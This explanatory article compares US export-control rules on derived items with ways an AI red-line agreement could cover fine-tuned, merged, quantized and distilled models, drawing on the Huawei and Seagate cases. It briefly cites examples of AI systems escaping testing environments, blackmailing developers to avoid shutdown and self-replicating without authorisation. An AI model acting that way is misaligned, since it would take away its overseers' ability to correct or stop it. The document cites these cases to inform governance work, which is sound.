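# Export control rules for derived items as precedents for binding fine-tuned and distilled AI models

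## What are derived-item rules, and why might AI red lines need them?

A derived-item rule extends a legal control on one item to other items made from it or with its help. The most developed examples are in United States export law, under which a machine built abroad can need an American licence because it contains American parts or because its maker used American technology. If the control covered only the original part, a buyer could easily avoid it by taking the part to a third country, building it into something larger and selling the result to anyone.

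An international agreement on dangerous AI models would run into the same difficulty. Suppose several states agree that nobody may release a certain model, or any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Someone with a copy of such a model then trains it a little further, blends it with a second model, or trains a new model on its answers. The result has a new name, different numerical weights and perhaps an owner in another country. An agreement that covers only the original would be easy to evade this way, but one that covers every model with some connection to the original may take in a large part of what the AI industry makes.

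Export lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for decades, but their answers apply to AI mostly by analogy. Only one US export rule has expressly covered modified AI models. The government issued it in January 2025, never enforced it, and rescinded it in November 2026.

### Making one model from another

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, made up of many simple processing units joined by connections. A model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of those connections, determine what it outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these numbers against examples. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing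 a finished model costs far less, so developers have a strong incentive to start from one that somebody else has already paid for.

A derived model is one that someone has made from one or more existing models by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by averaging them number by number, and usually requires models of the same design. Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight at lower precision, say in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It does not copy the teacher's weights,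 and the person training the student may never have had access to them.

DeepSeek-R1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers, has a family of this kind. As Bengio and colleagues recount, DeepSeek used R1's written reasoning to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3, which has much of R1's ability in mathematics, coding and document analysis. The fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune, merge or quantize R1 without asking the company. A prohibition that named only R1 would not cover any of these other models.

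A model also differs from a system, which is one or more models together with other components, such as a chat interface or a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. Because the filter is not part of the weights, someone who obtains the weights and builds on them does not get the filter. A system can therefore comply with a rule while a model derived from one of its models does not.

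### Red lines and what their drafters have written

A red line is an agreed prohibition on an AI behaviour, capability or use, regardless of its benefits. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the best-known proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They offer examples but endorse no particular list, and they report that six subjects came up at every workshop they held: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear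 weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

Neither the Call nor its long accompanying Q&A mentions fine-tuned, merged or distilled models. The Call would make "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds, but it is unclear whether that includes a hobbyist who merges two downloaded models.

How much this omission matters depends on the type of red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy blog, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A red line on a use binds the people who deploy or operate a system, even if the system is technically capable of the forbidden action. One of the Call's examples is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI. This ban does not need a derived-item rule,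 because it applies whether a general delegates the decision to an original model or a fine-tuned one.

A red line on a behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, even when instructed to, and to show this before release. Ancestry starts to matter when others modify a released model. Suppose a developer shows that its model refuses every request for help with biological weapons, then publishes the weights, and someone else fine-tunes them. The developer's evidence covers only the original model, and nobody has shown that the fine-tuned one still refuses.

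There would be little reason to trace a model's descent if behaviour tests worked well. The Call's behavioural examples describe what a system can do, such as replicating itself without human authorisation, so they cover any derived model that can do the same, whatever its origin. But compliance is hard to prove. The OECD blog post asks whether developers of current large language models can prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and concedes that "probably they cannot". Regulators with less access and many modified copies to check would presumably do worse. Descent might then substitute for some of the missing evidence, because a known dangerous capability in one model gives regulators reason to look hard at models made from it before anyone has tested them. A red line that names a particular model needs some account of descent in any case, since otherwise a trivial change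 to the weights would produce a model that the agreement does not name.

Most of what followed the Call in 2026 also concerned behaviour or general frameworks. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI, warning of existential risk*, reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used a September speech to ask the countries that host AI development and its supply chains to agree on red lines. His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail developers to avoid being turned off. His description does not refer to where such a system came from.

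Later that month the Call's two managing organisations joined a third group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The statement comes closer to derivation because it concerns how one generation of models contributes to the next. But limiting that process is different from extending a prohibition on one model to the models derived from it.

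The Call's deadline looks out of reach. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that cooperation should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. States were still discussing what the framework should contain, and its wording remains open.

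One unofficial draft treaty does deal with modified models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, chiefly by limiting the computation used in training. It would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Its definition of a training run expressly includes fine-tuning, and it sets a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of a finished model, including any model older than the agreement. Inspectors would have to approve runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance. According to the draft, the limit for finished models is lower because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models, and states cannot stop people from using those models but can stop large modifications.

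For example, DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so nobody would be allowed to train a new model on that scale. People could keep using R1 and modify it up to the lower limit.

The draft therefore limits the computation used to modify a model, whichever model it started from. A fine-tuning run below 10<sup>22</sup> operations needs no approval, even if the starting model is dangerous. The drafters estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform that many operations. Averaging the weights of two models takes hardly any computation and is arguably not a training run, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights and simple averaging optimises nothing. A limit on computation may well suit the drafters' purpose, which is to stop capabilities from growing,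 but it would do much less to keep an existing dangerous capability from spreading through modifications that take little computation.

### The Export Administration Regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS also maintains the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are designated EAR99.

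The reach of the regulations depends on the phrase "subject to the EAR", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* uses to describe the items and activities under BIS jurisdiction. BIS warns exporters not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. An exporter first works out whether the item is under US jurisdiction, then checks the other parts of the regulations to see whether they require a licence for that item, destination and recipient. Many items are subject to the EAR but need no licence for most destinations.

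All items in the United States are subject to the EAR, including goods in transit between two other countries, and so are all US-origin items anywhere in the world. Exclusions include published information and software, and the results of fundamental research. The exclusion for published material is relevant to AI because many developers publish their weights.

Items made abroad can become subject to the EAR in two ways. First, a foreign product that contains controlled US components or software is subject to the EAR if the US share of its value exceeds a set percentage. For certain items, any such content is enough. Second, a foreign product, even one with no US parts, can be subject to the EAR if its maker produced it directly with specified technology or software, or in a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. BIS explains the second route at length in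 guidance titled *Foreign Direct Product Rules*.

Applied to AI, the first idea becomes a content test, which measures how much of the original model is present in the new one. It fits fine-tuned, merged and quantized models most naturally, because each contains the original's weights in altered form. The second becomes a lineage test, which depends on whether someone used the original to make the new model. It is the obvious fit for distillation, since the student model contains none of the teacher's weights but gets part of its ability from the teacher's answers. These pairings are an analogy, because the general provisions on content and direct products concern commodities, software and technology, and were not written with student models in mind.

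### Licensing a transfer and prohibiting conduct

Export controls mainly license transfers, which limits how much AI red lines can borrow from them. The controls apply when an item leaves the country, moves from one foreign country to another or changes hands within one. Even under the harsher rules, the authority can still approve a transfer. For example, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for certain foreign-made items involving a specified group of companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties under special restrictions. But it reviews applications case by case where the items can support telecommunications equipment only below the 5G level. An official may therefore approve a chip for one purpose and refuse it for another.

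A red line prohibits conduct, whoever the customer is, and no office licenses exceptions. The contrast with export controls is imperfect, because the EAR also restrict some activities, such as support by US persons for the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and one of the Call's examples, a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents for cyberattack, is close to a control on transfer. But the difference matters for any test of derivation. If an export rule defines derived items too broadly, makers of harmless goods have to apply for licences, which mostly means delay and paperwork, whereas an equally broad red line would make harmless models illegal.

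This suggests borrowing the EAR's two-step structure as well as its tests. A new model descended from a prohibited one could fall under the agreement's jurisdiction, and its developer would then have notice or testing obligations, but whether the model was prohibited would still depend on what it can do. A developer who had removed the dangerous capability could therefore avoid the prohibition, which would be impossible if descent alone were a violation.

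The other large difference is who makes the rules. The United States alone decides what is subject to the EAR and can amend the definition when it likes. A red line would need many states to accept the same text. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines envisage a treaty, national laws to implement it, and an international body to verify compliance, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate centres on dangerous capabilities, which developers would have to rule out before a model reaches the market, and that governance in the countries it surveys does not match this approach well. Negotiators would therefore struggle to find national rules to draw on for the subjects with the greatest potential for harm. They would also have to agree on what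 counts as a derived model, because if one state's definition were narrower than the rest, developers could do their fine-tuning there.

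## How does the foreign direct product rule reach goods made abroad?

The foreign direct product rule is section 734.9 of the EAR. Whether it covers an item depends mainly on how the item was made. The section contains several related rules, each of which specifies some technology or software and adds conditions about the foreign item, its destination or its buyer.

### Direct products and the plants that make them

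The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024), a table of the versions then in force, defines the term on which they all depend. A direct product is the immediate product "produced directly by the use of technology or software", which can be a process or service as well as a good. In the EAR, technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe. If a French company builds a radar from American blueprints, the radar is the direct product of American technology.

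A machine is neither technology nor software, so this definition alone would miss most of what a modern factory makes. The second route therefore covers items made by a complete plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. When the Bureau of Industry and Security reorganised the rule in February 2022, it repeated its view that any equipment involved in any stage of production is essential. A factory with hundreds of machines therefore meets the test if one of them, perhaps an inspection tool, is a direct product of the specified technology, regardless of how much that machine contributed.

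The plant route adds a step because the technology is used to make a machine, which then makes the product. Most versions of the rule treat the machine the same way whether it was built in the United States or elsewhere.

The word "immediate" cuts off longer chains less firmly than it seems to. The oldest version of the rule starts only from technology or software of US origin. Several newer versions start, on the first route, from any specified technology or software that is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), the first of two rules aimed at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, explains that this category includes foreign technology that came under US jurisdiction through its American content or through the direct product rule itself. One foreign product can then be the starting point for another. Anyone drafting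 a lineage test for AI models would have to decide whether it should restart this way at each generation.

### Lineage is only the first condition

No version of the rule covers everything made with US technology. Each applies only to certain destinations, recipients or uses, and many also cover only listed kinds of item. The table sets out six versions as they stood in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations in April 2026.

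| Version | What the foreign item must be | Where it must be going, or to whom |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Subject to national security controls | Country groups that include China and Russia |
| Entity List, footnote 1 (Huawei) | Any item | A transaction or product known to involve a footnote 1 company |
| Russia and Belarus | On the control list or in either of two supplementary lists | Known to be going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into certain equipment made there or going there |
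| Supercomputer | Any item | Known to be for a supercomputer in or bound for China or Macau |
| Advanced computing | Specified advanced chips, computers and related technology | Anywhere in the world |
| Chipmaking equipment | Specified advanced equipment | Known to be going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China |

BIS has usually made the rule broad in the items it covers or in the destinations, but not both. The Huawei version covers any type of item, even a screw if it was made with specified equipment, but only in dealings connected with a short list of companies. The advanced computing version applies worldwide, but only to a narrow class of products.

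Many of the conditions depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. It also publishes "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. One is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List. BIS can also notify a company individually that a particular foreign item is subject to the EAR. If an official gives this notice orally, a written one must follow within two working days.

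As elsewhere in the EAR, an item can be within US jurisdiction without needing a licence under the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule kept that version's worldwide reach. But the destination-based licence requirements apply to three groups of countries, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A covered chip shipped to an ordinary German company would be within US jurisdiction but would not trigger those requirements.

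Conditions based on who will receive the item would not carry over to a red line, which applies to everyone. Its drafters would instead have to narrow a broad lineage test by what the derived model is or can do. Of the six versions of the rule, the advanced computing version is the closest to what they would need, because it narrows its test with a list of products.

### One chip, from design software to a listed buyer

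Suppose an American company sells chip-design software to a firm in Taiwan, and the software falls under one of the control-list entries that the Huawei version names. The firm uses it to design a processor. The design is the immediate product of the software, so it qualifies under the first route. BIS used much the same example in May 2020, with Huawei as the designer.

The design firm then sends its design to a factory, also in Taiwan. The factory uses an etching tool that a Japanese company built with specified American technology. The tool is a direct product of that technology and a major component of the factory. The processors would therefore satisfy the second route even if the design firm had used no American software.

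So far nothing has come under US jurisdiction through the Huawei version, because nobody on the Entity List is involved. If the factory sells the processors to a carmaker with no connection to Huawei, that version does not apply. (The advanced computing version might, if the processor were powerful enough.)

Suppose the factory sells the processors to a server manufacturer and knows that Huawei has ordered the servers. The Huawei version applies when the seller knows that its item will go into equipment that a footnote 1 company has produced, purchased or ordered. The processors are therefore subject to the EAR, and the factory needs a licence to ship them to the server manufacturer, even though that manufacturer is not on any list.

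The use of the design software and the etching tool brings the processor under the rule, but not a server that contains it. Assembling the server makes no direct use of either, and the Huawei version has no clause for items that contain a covered chip. The server could still come under US jurisdiction in other ways. The assembly plant might use a testing machine derived from specified US technology, in which case the second route would cover the server too. Or the server might contain enough controlled American content by value, which is a separate test. Otherwise, the server manufacturer could sell to Huawei without BIS's permission, if it could get the processors.

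In practice, the restriction applies earlier in the supply chain, to the sale of the processor. It depends on the factory knowing where its product will end up two transactions later.

### Machines that merely contain a chip

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule's tracing of lineage beyond the chip for one class of goods, the machines that make other chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two new versions of the rule. One version covers specified advanced equipment bound for Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of equipment for companies with a "footnote 5" designation on the Entity List. In the April 2026 text, the second version also applies to plants that make advanced chips in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

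Both versions reach equipment that satisfies either of the usual routes. They also reach equipment containing a commodity from a plant that uses tools derived from US technology, and a note confirms that one integrated circuit is enough. Suppose a South Korean company designs and builds a deposition machine, which lays thin films onto silicon wafers, with no American help. Its control board holds a cheap chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses a tool derived from US technology. If the machine is of a specified type and the company knows that it is going to China, the machine is subject to the EAR, even though its only link to US technology is through the tool used in the chip factory.

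The new versions of the rule combine tests of lineage and content, which export law otherwise keeps separate. A chip counts if it derives from US technology, and a machine counts if it contains any such chip, however small the chip's share of the machine. BIS paired these versions with provisions that also remove the content threshold for machines containing US-origin chips, so that a toolmaker would gain nothing by swapping foreign-made chips for US-origin ones, or the reverse.

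A toolmaker can rarely trace every chip on its circuit boards back to the machines that made it, so BIS guidance uses a kind of presumption. It treats any integrated circuit in a specified machine as a red flag that the machine is covered, and the exporter has to resolve the flag before shipping. BIS justified this with supply-chain data, from which it concluded that chip factories widely use American tools or foreign tools derived from American technology. The exporter therefore has to show that a particular chip is an exception, and BIS does not have to prove how each chip was made. A regulator of AI models could do the same if most models of some type were known to descend from a few originals, though developers of the exceptions would have to pay to prove their models' origins.

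### How the rule grew

The parts of the EAR that first contained the rule in its modern form date from 1996, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *The Export Administration Regulations; Editorial Revisions, Clarifications, and Corrections*. For years the rule was limited to national security. It covered only the products of US technology sensitive enough that the foreign recipient had to give a written assurance about where the technology and its products would go. The foreign product also had to be under national security controls and be going to a country of concern. BIS's *Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010) clarified the scope of this version. Later versions for military items and spacecraft followed the same pattern, with both the input and the output on the control list.

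BIS redesigned the foreign direct product rule in response to Huawei. It had put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, which required a licence for anything subject to the EAR. But chips made in Taiwan with American tools mostly fell outside the EAR, so Huawei could keep buying them. BIS's rule of 15 May 2020, published in the Federal Register four days later, made jurisdiction depend on the buyer. It dropped the requirement that the foreign product be of a controlled type, and it expanded the qualifying inputs to include some widely used technology and software that BIS otherwise controls only lightly. It allowed chips already in production to be delivered until 14 September.

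The May rule applied only to chips that a factory made to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy standard processors designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), published on 20 August. Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020) explains that the new text removed the condition that Huawei had produced or developed the item or the technology behind it. The rule now covered an item if its production depended on US technology or software and Huawei was involved in the transaction.

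BIS then reused this approach. On 3 February 2022 it gathered the existing versions of the rule into section 734.9. On 3 March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it published a version for Russia, and it added Belarus within days. On 13 October 2022 it published the advanced computing and supercomputer versions, aimed at China, and widened the coverage of companies on the Entity List. It published a version for Iran on 27 February 2023 and the two equipment versions on 5 December 2024.

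In August 2024 the advanced computing version still depended on particular destinations or on where the buyer was headquartered. A January 2025 BIS rule made it worldwide and added a version for AI model weights, which BIS rescinded in November 2026.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the Entity List versions of the rule to cover any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

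The history suggests that a derived-item rule that starts narrow is easy to widen, at least for a single government that can amend it without a vote or a negotiation. Some changes closed loopholes, as in August 2020, while others applied the same design to new targets, such as Russia and Iran. Closing a gap like the one that lasted from May to August 2020 would take much longer under a treaty.

### Huawei's chip supply and the Seagate penalty

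After the May 2020 rule, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the processors Huawei designed for its phones, stopped taking new orders from Huawei, and it ended shipments when the grace period ran out. Huawei had shipped more smartphones than any other company in the second quarter of that year. In November it sold Honor, its budget phone brand, and its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. The direct product rule does not account for the whole fall, because selling Honor removed revenue and Huawei's new phones had already lost Google's apps after the 2019 listing. The US government licensed the American chip designer Qualcomm to supply 4G processors, so Huawei could keep making phones, but its new models had no 5G for almost three years.

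Most suppliers complied, with the exception of Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives with factories in Asia. Its two main competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei after the August 2020 rule, but Seagate announced that it would continue. Between August 2020 and September 2021, it shipped Huawei about 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million to settle the case. This was the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history at that time, and BIS estimated that it was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales.

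The dispute was about how far back in production the rule applies. According to BIS, Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacture, when it should have considered the whole process, including the inspection of disk surfaces with laser equipment derived from specified US technology. BIS was applying the broad reading of "essential" equipment to a product that has little to do with telecommunications chips. The case ended in a settlement, so no court reviewed that reading. But a company that depends on American suppliers and customers has good reason not to challenge it in court.

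The knowledge condition proved easier to get around. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. The dies had apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that TSMC had treated as an ordinary customer. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In January 2025 BIS responded by presuming that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restricts how companies can overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list.

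### Did the rule work, or only delay Huawei?

Huawei's recovery became visible in August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre process. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had risen to 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 level.

People who think the rule worked point to how far Huawei fell behind. In 2020, TSMC was making Huawei's phone processors on a 5-nanometre process, among the most advanced in the world. In late 2025, SMIC's best process for Huawei still packed transistors less densely than that, while Huawei's competitors had advanced two generations in those five years. If the aim was to keep a particular company away from the leading edge for as long as possible, this is a substantial result.

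The opposing case is that the rule created a protected market for Chinese suppliers. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers, and its orders and engineers went to SMIC instead. In December 2024, BIS itself described China supporting semiconductor research, building alternative factories and funding domestic toolmakers in response to the equipment restrictions. Each success in these efforts weakens the next rule, because the direct product rule does not reach a factory without American-derived tools.

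The same account notes that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades, so the rule cannot have created that ambition, though it probably gave companies a stronger commercial reason to share it. No one can cleanly separate the rule's effect from that of other controls. The Netherlands, for example, has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, which explains much of SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond 7 nanometres. On balance, the evidence supports a long delay at the leading edge, with the drawback that the United States has less influence over the supply chain.

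SMIC's part in the recovery also shows that the rule, however well drafted, is less of a deterrent to a company with little American business to lose. SMIC used American-derived tools and Huawei was the buyer, so on its face the rule covered those processors as fully as it had covered TSMC's. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Congress in March 2024 that SMIC had potentially broken US law. But SMIC was already on the Entity List and had little American business left, whereas TSMC and Seagate could not operate without American suppliers and customers.

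An AI developer in SMIC's position would be even harder to restrain. Huawei needed new chips for every batch of phones, so cutting off the factory hurt the company within months. A developer that already has a model's weights can fine-tune the model without further deliveries and copy the result as many times as it likes.

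## How do content thresholds work, and when is there none?

A foreign-made product can also come under US jurisdiction because it contains controlled US content. Under section 734.4 of the EAR, the product stays outside the regulations if that content makes up no more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's April 2026 text, the threshold was 25% for most destinations and 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which contain states that the United States regards as supporting terrorism or has placed under a unilateral embargo, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

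### Calculating the share

Supplement No. 2 to the same part of the regulations gives the formula:

Share of US content (%) = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

Suppose a German company makes a measuring instrument that sells for $1,000 and contains $200 of controlled American parts, a 20% share. Under this test, the company can send the instrument to India without a US licence because the share is below the 25% limit, but a shipment to Cuba is subject to the EAR because the limit there is 10%. A share exactly equal to the limit does not make the instrument subject to the EAR.

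A part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence to be sent on its own to the instrument's destination. Suppose the instrument also contains $150 of American parts in the EAR99 category, which need a licence for Cuba but not for India. The controlled share is still 20% for India but rises to 35% for Cuba. If none of the parts needs a licence for France, the share for France is zero. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the calculation for different destinations, and again whenever BIS changes its controls.

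Both values in the formula are market prices. The American parts count at the price they would fetch where the company makes the instrument, and the instrument counts at its price where the company sells it. The company may not reduce either value through depreciation or a discount between branches of the same group. For software, the maker can include an estimate of all future sales in the value of the finished program, so American code bought for a fixed fee is a smaller share of a program that the maker expects to sell widely.

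If the share is over the limit, the whole instrument is subject to the EAR, including its rules on particular customers. Those rules don't affect how the share is calculated. A foreign product with 26% controlled content therefore needs a US licence to go to a company on the Entity List, but one with 24% does not, unless a direct product rule covers it. This was one limit on the effect of Huawei's 2019 listing.

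Price is practical to measure because companies already keep invoices, but it is a poor guide to how much a part matters. It would work even less well for AI models, many of which developers give away. Where there is no market price, the supplement allows other reliable methods, including the cost of production. By cost, if someone spent $10,000 fine-tuning a model that had cost several million dollars to train, the original would account for more than 99% of the new model's value, however much the fine-tuning had changed its behaviour. A content test for AI would probably need to measure something in the weights.

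The United States introduced content thresholds to settle a major trade dispute with its allies. Before March 1987, any amount of American content brought a foreign product under US jurisdiction, and allies objected strenuously to controls on goods with trivial amounts of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008). BIS extended the thresholds to software and technology in 1996.

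### What counts as incorporated

Until 2008 the supplement did not count accessories as incorporated if they were merely mounted in the same rack as foreign equipment or connected to it by a cable. BIS then replaced this exclusion with a rule that a US item counts as incorporated only if the foreign equipment needs it to function, sellers customarily include it with the equipment, and the two leave the country together.

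The 2008 rule also let manufacturers count some software as part of the hardware it comes with. BIS gave the example of a printer driver, which the customer installs on a computer rather than in the printer. But this applies only to lightly controlled software. BIS excluded the rest because some software controlled for national security or non-proliferation reasons can improve the capabilities of equipment controlled for the same reasons. Without this exclusion, a company could have bundled a sensitive program with an expensive machine so that the program made up only a small share of the total price.

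A note in the supplement separates the content test from the lineage test. Technology and source code used to design or produce a foreign commodity or program do not count as incorporated in it. A processor made in Taiwan with American software and tools can therefore have zero US content, which is why BIS turned to the direct product rule to stop Huawei's chip supply.

A content test modelled on the supplement would miss distillation for the same reason, at least if a student model counts as a product and its teacher as a tool.

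### Technology mixed with technology

The result can differ when both the source and the new item are technology, such as a set of instructions. The 25% and 10% limits still apply, but section 734.4 applies them to foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" controlled US technology, even if the foreign technology doesn't copy it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Interpretations*, part 770 of the EAR, states the principle more fully. US technology keeps its American origin when someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it with technology from elsewhere. Technical data that a foreign engineer prepares from that US technology is subject to the EAR in the same way as the original, unless the US share is within the de minimis limits. The principle seems to be general, although the section's heading refers only to exports to Country Group D:1, which includes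 China and Russia. Section 734.4 cites part 770 for the principles on commingled technology without limiting them to those destinations.

Suppose a Brazilian engineering firm has a controlled American manual for running a chemical plant. The firm consults it while writing its own manual for a different plant, and adds data from Japan and from its own tests. Even if the new manual repeats no sentences from the original, it draws on US technology, so the firm has to work out what share of the new manual's value is American. A pump that the firm builds with the help of the American manual is treated differently, because the pump does not incorporate the manual.

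BIS checks companies' calculations for technology, which is harder to value than parts. Before relying on the threshold for technology, a company must file a one-time report that describes the technology, states its market value and explains how the company reached that value. If BIS does not respond within thirty days, the company can go ahead. If BIS raises questions in that time, the company must wait until BIS confirms the calculation. BIS once required the same report for software but dropped that requirement in 2008, after reviewing many reports and finding that companies were calculating correctly. It kept the report for technology because it had received too few technology reports to judge, and because the scope and value of technology are harder to determine.

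For AI, much would depend on whether a model is more like a product or a body of technical knowledge. BIS's January 2025 rule put model weights under a technology entry on the control list, which makes the rules on mixed technology the closer comparison. A student model that learns from a teacher's answers has arguably "consulted" the teacher, much as the Brazilian engineers consulted their manual. But applying those rules would require estimating how much of the student's value came from the teacher, and BIS found that kind of estimate difficult for ordinary technical documents.

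### When content stops counting

Under what BIS calls the second incorporation principle, exporters can leave American components out of the content calculation if the components are inside a separate foreign product that is then built into a larger one. BIS set out the principle in an advisory opinion dated 14 September 2009. Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule* describes it as a long-standing but previously unpublished policy.

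For example, a French company makes a flight data recorder worth $10,000 with $4,000 of controlled American parts. Sold on its own, the recorder has a US share of 40% and is subject to the EAR. If a foreign aircraft manufacturer buys the recorder and installs it, the $4,000 does not count towards the American share of the aircraft, but parts the manufacturer bought directly from American suppliers still count.

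The recorder must already be a "discrete product" when the aircraft manufacturer gets it. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance on Second Incorporation Principle Under De Minimis Rule* lists the signs BIS looks for. The recorder is more likely to qualify if the sale was at arm's length or if the seller regularly offers the recorder by itself. If the aircraft manufacturer helped to design the recorder or chose its components, BIS is likely to treat the work as one production process and count the American parts. Without a discrete-product requirement, a manufacturer could have a subcontractor assemble all the American components first and then claim that none of them counted.

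The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the principle on the grounds that foreign buyers typically have little or no way to find out how much American content is in what they buy. The principle does not apply to components that have no de minimis threshold. It also has a weaker legal footing than the thresholds, because BIS described it as a practice and said it had no plans to write it into the regulations. The BIS *Advisory Opinions* page still listed the opinion in August 2026.

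The reason for the principle applies well to AI, since a developer who downloads a merged model may be unable to discover what went into it, let alone into its ingredients. But a finished flight recorder takes years and a factory to produce, whereas someone can merge two models in an afternoon and publish the result under a new name. If a content test for models ignored everything before the last independent release, people could easily reset the count. BIS's questions about who designed the intermediate product, and for whom, would help only where regulators could get honest answers.

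### Where any amount is enough

Section 734.4 begins with a list of cases in which a foreign item is subject to the EAR no matter how little US content it has. Lawyers often call this a see-through rule, because the control on a part still applies when the part is inside something else. The table lists the main cases in the April 2026 text.

| US content | Foreign item | Destination |
|---|---|---|
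| Controlled encryption technology | Encryption technology | Any |
| Specified jet-engine technology | Technology that draws on it | Any |
| Most military and spacecraft items on the Commerce list | Any | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Certain minor military and spacecraft parts | Any | Country Groups E:1 and E:2, Belarus, China and Russia |
| Controlled semiconductors other than memory | Computers above a set performance | Specified countries, depending on performance |
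| Integrated circuits in the listed electronics, computer and telecommunications categories | Specified chipmaking equipment | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, or certain listed companies and advanced chip plants |

BIS has usually removed the threshold only for particular destinations. The two cases that apply worldwide both concern technology, presumably because a small amount of know-how can be decisive and its share of a product's price is a poor measure of its importance. The jet-engine entry treats derived knowledge more strictly than anything else in the section. Its wording is almost the same as that of the general principle on commingling, so if an engineer consults the specified American technology while developing new technology, the new technology falls under US jurisdiction, however small the American share.

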